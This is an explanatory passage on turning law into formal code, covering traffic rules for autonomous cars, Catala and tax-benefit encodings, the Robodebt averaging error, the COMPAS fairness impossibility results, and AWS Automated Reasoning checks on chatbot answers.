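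He proposes that designers adopt a policy that stays within the law, without trying to capture the law's full meaning. Government, industry and insurers could agree on such policies as standards, and RSS is a natural candidate. But a cautious policy can break the other half of Article 5. Police in California stopped a Google car for doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone because a queue had formed behind it. Google had capped the car's speed for safety. Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rule on impeding traffic would not have covered a shortfall of that size, because it applies only to cars travelling at least 54 km/h slower than they could be.

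Prakken also observes that some illegal driving is socially acceptable, such as slightly exceeding the speed limit when every car in the line does. He concludes that the law should guide autonomous cars but not be the only thing that governs them. This weakens the case for a gatekeeper that blocks every illegal action, although a car could still use a formal model of the law to detect its own violations.

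### Letting AI translate the traffic code

With language models, the translation takes much less work. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn German traffic rules and parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into temporal logic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys ways of connecting such formulas to the rest of a car's software. More recent projects produce other outputs. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) produces programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. Prolog suits rules with exceptions, because a program can assume that an exception doesn't apply unless it can prove that it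 does. Temporal logic is better for deadlines and sequences.

Even a perfect translation of the German code would not contain the numbers that decide most of the cases above. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the 20 km/h limit for "slightly faster" and the response time of 0.3 seconds themselves. A language model asked for a complete formula has to leave such values blank or supply them itself, and a plausible number in a long formula is easy to overlook. The Munich team's intermediate step, a precise version in ordinary language, would help if it listed every chosen value, because a lawyer who cannot read temporal logic could then object that 20 km/h is too much.

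## Tax and benefit decisions: statutes turned into programs

Tax and benefit statutes specify most of the numbers needed to apply them, such as rates, thresholds and age limits, whereas traffic law leaves someone to decide how much faster "slightly faster" is. Tax and benefit decisions are therefore largely calculations from the facts of a case, which makes these statutes look like the easiest part of law to recast formally. Governments have calculated taxes by computer for decades, but it is often hard to tell whether the program follows the statute. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes France's income tax system, which dates from 1990 and includes about 80,000 lines of code in a language that only a handful of experts can audit.

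### A rule and its exception in Catala

Catala is a programming language for statutes. Legislators usually state a general rule before its exceptions, sometimes many paragraphs before, whereas programmers often have to list the exceptions first. Catala lets programmers follow the order of the law. The table shows a shortened version of Section 121 of the US tax code, which concerns profits from selling a home.

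| The law, shortened | The program, simplified |
|---|---|
| A gain from selling one's main home is not taxable income | `uncapped = gain if the seller qualifies, otherwise $0` |
| The amount excluded may not exceed $250,000 | `cap = $250,000`; `excluded = the smaller of uncapped and cap` |
| For qualifying couples who file jointly, read $500,000 instead | `exception: if the couple qualifies, cap = $500,000` |

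To compute `cap`, the program checks the exceptions first. If none applies, it uses the general rule, and if exactly one applies, it uses that exception. If two apply and neither has priority over the other, it stops with an error. On a gain of $400,000, a single seller excludes $250,000 and pays tax on the other $150,000, while a qualifying couple excludes the full gain. This resembles the defeasible rules on keeping right, except that the programmer sets the ranking in advance by marking one rule as an exception to another.

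A programmer and a lawyer write the code together, placing each paragraph of the statute directly above its translation. Encoding about 15% of Section 121 took four two-hour sessions because the pair had to consider every situation that could arise. For example, the seller must have owned the home and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The program has to state that two years means 730 days, as a regulation specifies, and that the years of ownership and residence need not be the same. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) calls this condition ambiguous and notes that the Catala version follows one reading.

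Dates cause similar problems. One month after January 31 could be the last day of February or the first of March, and someone's entitlement may depend on which. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) explains that Catala programmers can now state the rounding rule where the law supplies one, and that an analysis tool can try to prove that the choice of rule doesn't affect the result.

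Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can read the resulting code. They replaced a "≤" with a "≥" in the code for the first paragraph of Section 121, then showed it to 18 French law students who had never programmed. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of the seven had spotted the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students didn't know US tax law. Still, most of those willing to certify the code missed a reversed inequality, much as people in the capture-the-flag study tended to approve faulty specifications.

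Catala also has a machine-checked proof, which shows that the most delicate step in compiling Catala into ordinary program code preserves the program's meaning. The proof does not cover the rest of the compiler or the encoding of any statute, so users must trust both.

### The error in the French benefits code

In a larger trial, Merigoux and colleagues encoded all the rules for calculating French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Its results on test cases matched those of the state's online simulator.

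They then read the simulator's source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found an error the tests had missed. Under article L755-12, the income cap on family benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca applied it anyway, and its developers corrected the code. *Closing the Loop* (2026) places this bug in the production software of the agency that pays the benefits, but the Catala paper shows only that it was in the simulator's code. A family could have received a wrong estimate, though nobody has shown that any family received a wrong payment.

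People found the error by working through every article, not because a prover rejected anything. Most checks on encoded law are comparisons like this one. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), Mlang, a modern compiler for the French tax code, passes all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers wrote for 2018. Other projects compare one calculator with another, which won't reveal a misreading that both share. The same paper found no earlier work that graded encoded rules against independent records of real outcomes as the law changed.

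### Separate coders, different programs

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants on an Australian project separately encoded four exceptions in the country's Copyright Act. They used defeasible deontic logic, defining basic terms and combining them into rules. On average, two coders shared 4.27% of their terms and none of their rules. In the second week, they agreed on the main terms in a two-hour meeting and then separately encoded three other sections. The overlap rose to 57.64% of terms but only 1.01% of rules. Standardising names and grammar raised those figures to 84.86% and 38.72%.

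These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement, because rules can differ in form and still give the same answers. For example, "if A or B, then C" is equivalent to the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". But some of the differences concerned the law itself. The Act lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, but one coder wrote them as plain statements instead of obligations. One version also merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court has considered the two separately.

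A later experiment gave two groups of four coders a fixed method, with standard sentence patterns for building terms. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a significant improvement in agreement. Greater agreement makes it easier to divide a long statute among several people, but it doesn't show that the encodings are right, since a shared method can lead everyone to the same mistake.

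In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool, and checked for mistakes. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, child support and most student loans. Courts all agree that each debt must be considered separately, so a person who owes child support may still have other debts cancelled.

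Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from each kind of team. Some tools ruled out relief for anyone who owed child support, without any questions about their other debts. Several teams of computer scientists thought a fraudster could escape repayment by taking out a student loan. The law students generally understood the statute, but much of that understanding was lost when they passed flowcharts or outlines to their partners. Half of the law students took no part in testing the finished tool.

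The teams were students who had at most five hours, so the experiment resembles a legal hackathon more than commercial tax software development. The poor results are still striking because they concern law with a settled meaning, which advocates of encoded law consider safe to automate. They also give reason to doubt that adding a lawyer to the team is a sufficient remedy. In Catala's sessions, by contrast, the lawyer follows the code as the programmer writes it, and the one mixed team that succeeded worked in a similar way. Its law student learned how the program's files fitted together and eventually wrote instructions that were close to code.

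### No vehicles in the park

The bankruptcy excerpt also contains the phrase "undue hardship", which has no settled meaning. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause such hardship. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed such terms in the 1950s with the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a working military truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. Hart used the term "open texture" to mean that people can agree on the clear cases without having settled how a word applies to cases nobody has thought of.

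A programmer can easily write "if x is a vehicle, x is forbidden", but the program then needs a value for "x is a vehicle" whenever someone arrives with an electric scooter. A list of vehicles would supply that value, but it would decide the scooter's case before anyone had considered it. An official could instead enter the answer, but that would leave the difficult part of the decision outside the program.

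None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase and left users to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from an unrelated area of law, and one dropped it, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. The law students knew that courts have developed standards for hardship. Most US courts ask whether the debtor can maintain a minimal standard of living, whether the situation is likely to last, and whether the debtor has tried in good faith to repay. A minority consider all the relevant circumstances. Five of the six mixed teams turned these standards into strict tests harsher than the law, and the sixth referred users to a lawyer.

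Maierhofer and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they set a 20 km/h limit for "slightly faster", but here the consequences are worse for the person affected. A debtor who fails an invented test may never take the case to a judge who would have granted relief.

### Robodebt and the wrong specification

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took the total for a longer period, often a year, and spread it evenly across the fortnights.

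Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Correct benefit | Averaged income | Benefit based on the average |
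|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$200 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$200 |

The person claims only while out of work, reports no income and correctly receives 13 × 600 = A$7,800. The program uses the average and calculates an entitlement of 13 × 200 = A$2,600. It therefore reports a debt of A$5,200, although the person owes nothing.

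The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, "neither produced accurate results nor complied with" the legal rules for calculating income. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Commission, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

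These findings concern the specification. An execution error would have been something like dividing A$26,000 by 25, or subtracting the wrong benefit. A proof of correctness could have ruled out such errors by establishing a theorem of this form:

For every person and every fortnight, the program takes income to be the annual total divided by 26 and calculates the debt as the benefit paid minus the benefit due on that income.

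A checker could have accepted a proof of this theorem, and the A$5,200 debt would have been consistent with the theorem. The proof would have shown that the program made no errors in averaging everyone's income.

Proving a debt correct under the statute would have required knowing when someone earned the money, which the annual total in the tax records doesn't show. A cautious specification could apply sound over-approximation to the evidence, allowing a debt only if every pattern of earnings that fits the total would produce one. In the example, all the earnings could fall in the fortnights without a claim, so the program could raise no debt. Even if someone drew A$600 in each of the year's 26 fortnights while earning A$26,000 in total, the program could establish a debt of only A$600, because nearly all the money might have arrived in a single fortnight. With steady earnings, the true debt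 would be A$10,400. To recover real overpayments lawfully, the government would have needed payslips or other evidence about each fortnight, which averaging let it avoid gathering.

Catala's layout might have made the fault easier to see by placing the line that divides by 26 directly below a provision about fortnightly income. That would have given critics better evidence, but it would not have made anyone act on it. People had already seen the fault, and the Commission heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme continued. A Federal Court case finally established in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful.

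### Letting AI write the tax program

Much of the cost of encoding law has been expert labour. Researchers translated parts of the US tax code into Prolog for a test set called SARA. They warned in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) that the work required domain experts and that small mistakes could cause "catastrophic failure". Language models now do much of this translation.

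*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used SARA to compare several ways of calculating tax in 100 invented cases. In the first, a model read the statutes and facts and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both into a Prolog program, which a separate program ran. In the third, experts had already translated the statutes, so the model translated only the facts, with five similar solved cases as examples. If the Prolog program failed to run, the system gave no answer.

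| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Estimated cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 calculates the tax | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 translates statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5 calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 translates only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| The same, but two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

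The cost estimate includes overpaid tax, penalties for serious underpayment, and $270, the average American's filing cost, whenever the system gives no answer. The cheapest method costs an estimated $16, give or take about $10, which is about 6% of the cost of ordinary filing. Requiring two attempts to agree removes three errors but costs more, because five more people have to file in the usual way. The estimates leave out the cost of the experts' work on the statutes. They also count small underpayments as free, although these cost the government money.

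GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it translated the statutes than when it calculated the tax directly, although it also gave fewer wrong answers. Its best single-attempt result still had nine errors, even though experts had encoded the law and Prolog applied it exactly, so the remaining weak point was translating the facts. Real cases would be harder, because SARA uses statutes edited to remove ambiguity.

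Newer models do much better on a larger task. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with one function for each box on a form. Their system runs the program on sample returns, compares every box with the expected value, and has the model rewrite any function that gives a wrong value. They then tested the finished program on returns that accountants had written separately. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right when it calculated them directly, and 66% with web search. Translating the forms into Lean raised this to 95%, and repairing the program raised it to 100%.

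Lean serves here mainly as a programming language, and the 100% comes from test returns that exercise only about 73% of the program's branches. A rule for an unusual taxpayer could therefore be wrong without affecting the score. To address this, Han and colleagues randomly chose 50 boxes from a version that Claude Opus 5.5 had written, and had an AI agent try to prove that each function always gave the same result as a human-written reference. The agent proved this for 43 boxes and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of the differences came from errors in the generated code, and the seventh came from an error in the reference, which gave certain widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

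This is a good use of proof, because it covers cases that no sample return contains. But it still compares two programs that both follow the tax agency's forms. Han and colleagues chose those forms partly because officials had already interpreted the statute when they wrote them. Even a perfect translation will therefore repeat any legal errors in the forms.

### Consistency, appeals and discretion

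A program gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded facts, whereas two caseworkers may give different ones. But the program also repeats any mistake in every case the mistake affects. A careless caseworker might have issued false debts to a few hundred people, but Robodebt issued them to hundreds of thousands.

Encoded law can also make decisions easier to contest. Catala can log each step of a calculation along with the passage of law behind it, so a family could see that the income cap had reduced its benefit and point to the article that exempts it. A language model's explanation is less useful for an appeal, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The advantage depends on the government publishing the code and on officials correcting it when they lose an appeal. Courts also still make the final decision on what a statute means, and Australian courts rule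 only on actual disputes, so they cannot approve an encoding in advance.

Discretion is harder to preserve in a program. The Australian coders marked vague terms with an asterisk for a person to decide, and a benefits program could likewise do the arithmetic and leave findings such as hardship to an official. This makes clear what the program doesn't decide, but it saves little work when the decision rests mostly on the official's finding. Legislators could instead write fewer open terms into statutes. If they replaced "undue hardship" with an income limit, debtors could predict the result and a computer could check it. But a debtor just above the limit with a seriously ill child could no longer ask a judge to consider the child's illness.

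## Bail risk scores: fairness definitions that cannot all be met

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has discretion, much like an official assessing hardship in benefit law. In many American courts, the judge also sees a computed score that estimates how likely the defendant is to commit another crime. Anyone with the records can compare these scores with what defendants later did. People also want the scores to be fair to defendants of different races. Researchers have defined this fairness in several exact ways and proved that a score can almost never satisfy all the definitions.

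### What ProPublica measured and what Northpointe answered

COMPAS is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe. It uses a defendant's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to produce scores from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly for decisions about release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores and looked up who had reoffended, which it defined as a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as a "higher risk" label and gives these counts:

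| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The last four rows follow from the counts:

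- The base rate is the share of the whole group who reoffended.
- The predictive value is the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffended.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk label.
- The false negative rate is the share of people who reoffended but had a low-risk label.

ProPublica called the tool biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* objected that this comparison of error rates ignores the groups' different base rates of reoffending, and that the scores are equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the higher-risk labels were right for each group, but pointed out that the wrong labels still hurt black defendants more.

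Both sides were right by their own measure, because they divided the same counts of wrong labels by different totals. The 805 black defendants wrongly labeled higher-risk were 37% of all black defendants with that label and 45% of those who did not reoffend. The 349 white defendants wrongly labeled higher-risk were 41% of all white defendants with that label but only 23% of those who did not reoffend. Northpointe's measure suits a judge who wants to know how far to trust a label, while ProPublica's suits a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly labeled.

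Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports a problem in how ProPublica built its two-year datasets, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The conflict between the two measures doesn't depend on those percentages.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that links the four quantities. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people:

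1. pN people reoffend, and the tool gives a higher-risk label to pN(1 − FNR) of them.
2. These correct labels are a share PPV of all higher-risk labels, so the number of wrong ones is pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people.

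| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Correct higher-risk labels (65% of them) | 390 | 312 |
| All higher-risk labels | 650 | 520 |
| Wrong higher-risk labels | 260 | 208 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The tool performs identically for the groups on two measures, yet people who will not reoffend are much more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. This can happen without anyone building prejudice into the tool.

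The designers can decide which measure to leave unequal. To lower that group's false positive rate from 43% to 29% while keeping the predictive value at 0.6, they would have to raise its false negative rate from 35% to 57%. The tool would then miss 340 of the 600 people who reoffend, instead of 210. In the Broward data, Chouldechova finds that the same change would raise the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70%.

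She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. Even small differences in predictive value allow a wide range of error rates. But two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which many people would also call unfair.

Unequal error rates matter most when a label leads to a penalty. If a court held everyone with a higher-risk label for 30 days and released everyone else at once, then by ProPublica's figures, black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who did not. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and a wrong higher-risk label then does much less damage. This is one reason *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) separates the fairness of a model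 from the justice of the decisions people make with it.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's equation concerns labels on either side of a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
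- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

To see why, let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The rearrangement fails only if y is 1, in which case x must be 0 and the score predicts perfectly.

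Neither exception is much use in practice. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions but doesn't help a judge distinguish between defendants. COMPAS is also far from perfect prediction, since ProPublica found that it ranked a pair of defendants correctly only about 64% of the time. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions.

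The result holds for any method of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates. A court that stops using COMPAS therefore still faces the conflict, though perhaps nobody is recording the data needed to detect it.

### What the definitions settled and what they left open

Before this work, a legislature could have required risk scores to be "unbiased", and both Northpointe and ProPublica would have said that the law supported them. The formal definitions showed exactly where the two sides disagreed and allowed researchers to prove that no better algorithm could resolve the disagreement. They also made it possible to quantify the drawback of each option, such as the 130 additional people whom the tool would miss in the example above. These results are an achievement for formalization, even though nobody has produced a verified bail system.

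But the mathematics doesn't determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. Trying to decide by comparing the harm from the two kinds of error requires another value judgment. If a false negative is k times as bad as a false positive, the total expected harm is lowest when the court gives a higher-risk label to everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k that range from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the cutoff anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. Like the braking rate in the formula for safe driving distances, k has to be chosen, and the choice determines how many people a court may detain to prevent one crime. Applying a single cutoff to everyone also favours equal treatment of equal scores over equal error rates.

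Skeptics of formal recasting are therefore right that a value judgment remains, but it is narrower than "what is fair?" because people can now choose between a few stated options with known consequences. A checker could then use court records to confirm, for example, that a score's predictive values had stayed within two percentage points of each other.

Such a check would still depend on the records. Police never identify many offenders, so some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of both groups reoffended, and that police caught 85% of the reoffenders in one group and 65% in the other. The records would show base rates of 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, although the true rates were equal. Nobody has shown that this happened there, but a check based only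 on arrests could not determine whether it did.

The prediction ProPublica tested also differs from the one a bail judge has to make. ProPublica looked at whether defendants would be arrested again within two years, whereas a bail decision concerns what they will do before trial and whether they will come to court. COMPAS has a separate score for failing to appear, which ProPublica did not analyse.

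### Choosing a criterion collectively

If experts cannot derive the right criterion, the people it affects might choose it. Part of the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded, is about how to do this for specifications in general. It is meant to produce processes in which diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known. The aim is to write specifications that are defensibly close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection.

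Deliberation could help with bail scores, because many people have probably never considered that fairness might mean several incompatible things. Participants could also decide that the label should lead to something less harmful than jail. But if they still disagree afterwards, somebody must choose a rule for combining their views, and that rule contains value judgments of its own. In an invented example, 100 residents rank the measures by how important it is to equalise them:

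| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Predictive value | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| 35 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value |
| 25 | False negative rate | False positive rate | Predictive value |

The same opinions produce a different specification under each of three voting rules. If the option with the most first choices wins, the residents choose predictive value. If the two leading options go to a runoff, the 25 residents whose first choice was eliminated switch to the false positive rate, which wins by 60 to 40. If the winner is the option that beats each of the others head-to-head, the residents choose the false negative rate, which beats predictive value by 60 to 40 and the false positive rate by 65 to 35.

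The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so a better voting rule won't solve the problem. Bargaining methods have a similar difficulty, because the result usually depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If the court would keep its current score, people who already benefit from that score can hold out for more. Somebody also has to decide who takes part, and whether defendants, victims and other residents count equally.

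This objection rules out a neutral procedure, but some procedures are still better than others. People who lose a vote have some reason to accept the result if they agreed to the rule before they knew which option it would favour. People have much less reason to accept a choice that a company made for them and kept secret.

### Courts and legislatures up to 2026

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned sentencing rather than bail. COMPAS had rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when refusing him probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it, but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that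 judges must give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Reports that contain a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The court cited ProPublica's findings and Northpointe's objection to them without deciding which measure of racial fairness should count. But it accepted COMPAS's use of gender, because a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women. In effect, this puts calibration first. Without calibration, the same label can mean different risks for men and women. ProPublica found that in Broward County, 47.5% of women labeled high-risk reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men.

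Virginia's 2025 law on AI in criminal justice covers bail. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires a human to take part in every decision about pretrial detention, sentencing or parole, and lets defendants challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. The legislature first approved a version that, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' summary, forbade basing such a decision solely on an AI recommendation. The final text dropped that wording, so a judge who followed the score every time would apparently comply. The law also doesn't specify which errors a score should equalise, and involving a judge doesn't avoid that choice, because the theorem applies to human estimates too.

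The European Union's AI Act bans predictions of crime that rest solely on profiling someone or assessing their personality. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not apply to tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. The Act classifies those tools as high-risk instead. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which were out for consultation in May 2026, include a tool that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending among their examples of high-risk systems. Such a tool cannot use the Act's exemption for minor tasks, because it profiles people, but the exemption is open to a program that only checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk assessment form.

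## Company policies: checking an AI agent's answers and actions against rules

A company checking an AI system against the company's rules has an advantage over a court using a risk score, because the company wrote the rules and can decide what they mean. Refund terms, leave entitlements and loan criteria also consist largely of if-then statements. Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns policies like these into logic and tests an AI system's answers against them. Companies also let AI agents take actions, such as changing a booking or paying a refund, and need rules for those too.

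### A question about parental leave

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the service with a question about parental leave. An employer uploads a handbook under which full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take the leave. A language model extracts three variables: `isFullTime` (true or false), `tenureMonths` (a whole number) and `eligibleForParentalLeave` (true or false). It then writes a rule that connects them:

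If `isFullTime` is true and `tenureMonths` > 12, then `eligibleForParentalLeave` is true.

An employee tells the company's chatbot that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Several language models separately translate this exchange into the policy's variables. The facts in the question become the premises `isFullTime` = true and `tenureMonths` = 18, and the answer becomes the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave` = true.

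If the translations agree, the service passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To test the claim, the solver can check whether the opposite of the claim is compatible with the rule and the premises. Since 18 is more than 12, the rule makes the employee eligible, so the opposite is impossible and the claim is valid. The solver reaches the other main verdicts in a similar way.

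| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | "Yes" to the employee above |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | "No" to the same employee |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | "Yes" to someone who hasn't mentioned working full-time |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | "I'm full-time and also part-time" |
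| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | "Can they take leave?", with no clue who "they" are |

The solver can catch mistakes that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presented the service. A revised version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example about park tickets. A senior has $35.40, and a chatbot says this is not enough for a low-season visit. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed, because the ticket costs $35.75 with the full senior discount. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the discount, but a senior who buys 15 of them pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable" instead of "valid".

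### Three places where errors enter

The first is the translation of the policy. The leave rule specifies who is eligible, but it doesn't make anyone ineligible. Suppose an employee with 3 months of service asks the same question and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. The rule doesn't apply below 12 months, so the solver can neither prove nor refute the claim and returns "satisfiable". It would also return "satisfiable" for the correct answer, no. The employer presumably meant that only people with more than 12 months of service qualify, but someone has to add that as a second rule.

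An and colleagues found a related fault when they formalized an airline's refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions much later. The translation left the exceptions out of the first rule, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The service returned "impossible", which helped people find the mistake. A gap in the original text may not produce a contradiction. For instance, the airline offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who fly anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that question.

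The models also make errors when they translate the answer. AWS suggests testing whether "2 years" becomes 24 months, and advises customers to put such conversions in the variable's description. By default, three translations must agree, which removes many random mistakes but not a misreading that all three models share. A wrong translation can also leave the verdict unchanged. For example, if "18 months" became 81, the verdict on the parental leave answer would still be "valid". *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a separate model to detect such errors.

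Finally, the service checks only the text it receives, not whether the premises in it are true. If an employee who started 3 months ago claims to have worked for 18, the service will find a "yes" to parental leave valid. An employer could avoid this by taking the length of service from payroll records instead of the employee's message. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to use a fake doctor's note to hand in homework late. The service may find the student's claim valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The service also doesn't block anything, so the company's software has to decide what to do with each verdict.

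### What Amazon's 99% measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't define the figure in its title or give a dataset for it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The evaluation by An and colleagues suggests that the figure means something much narrower.

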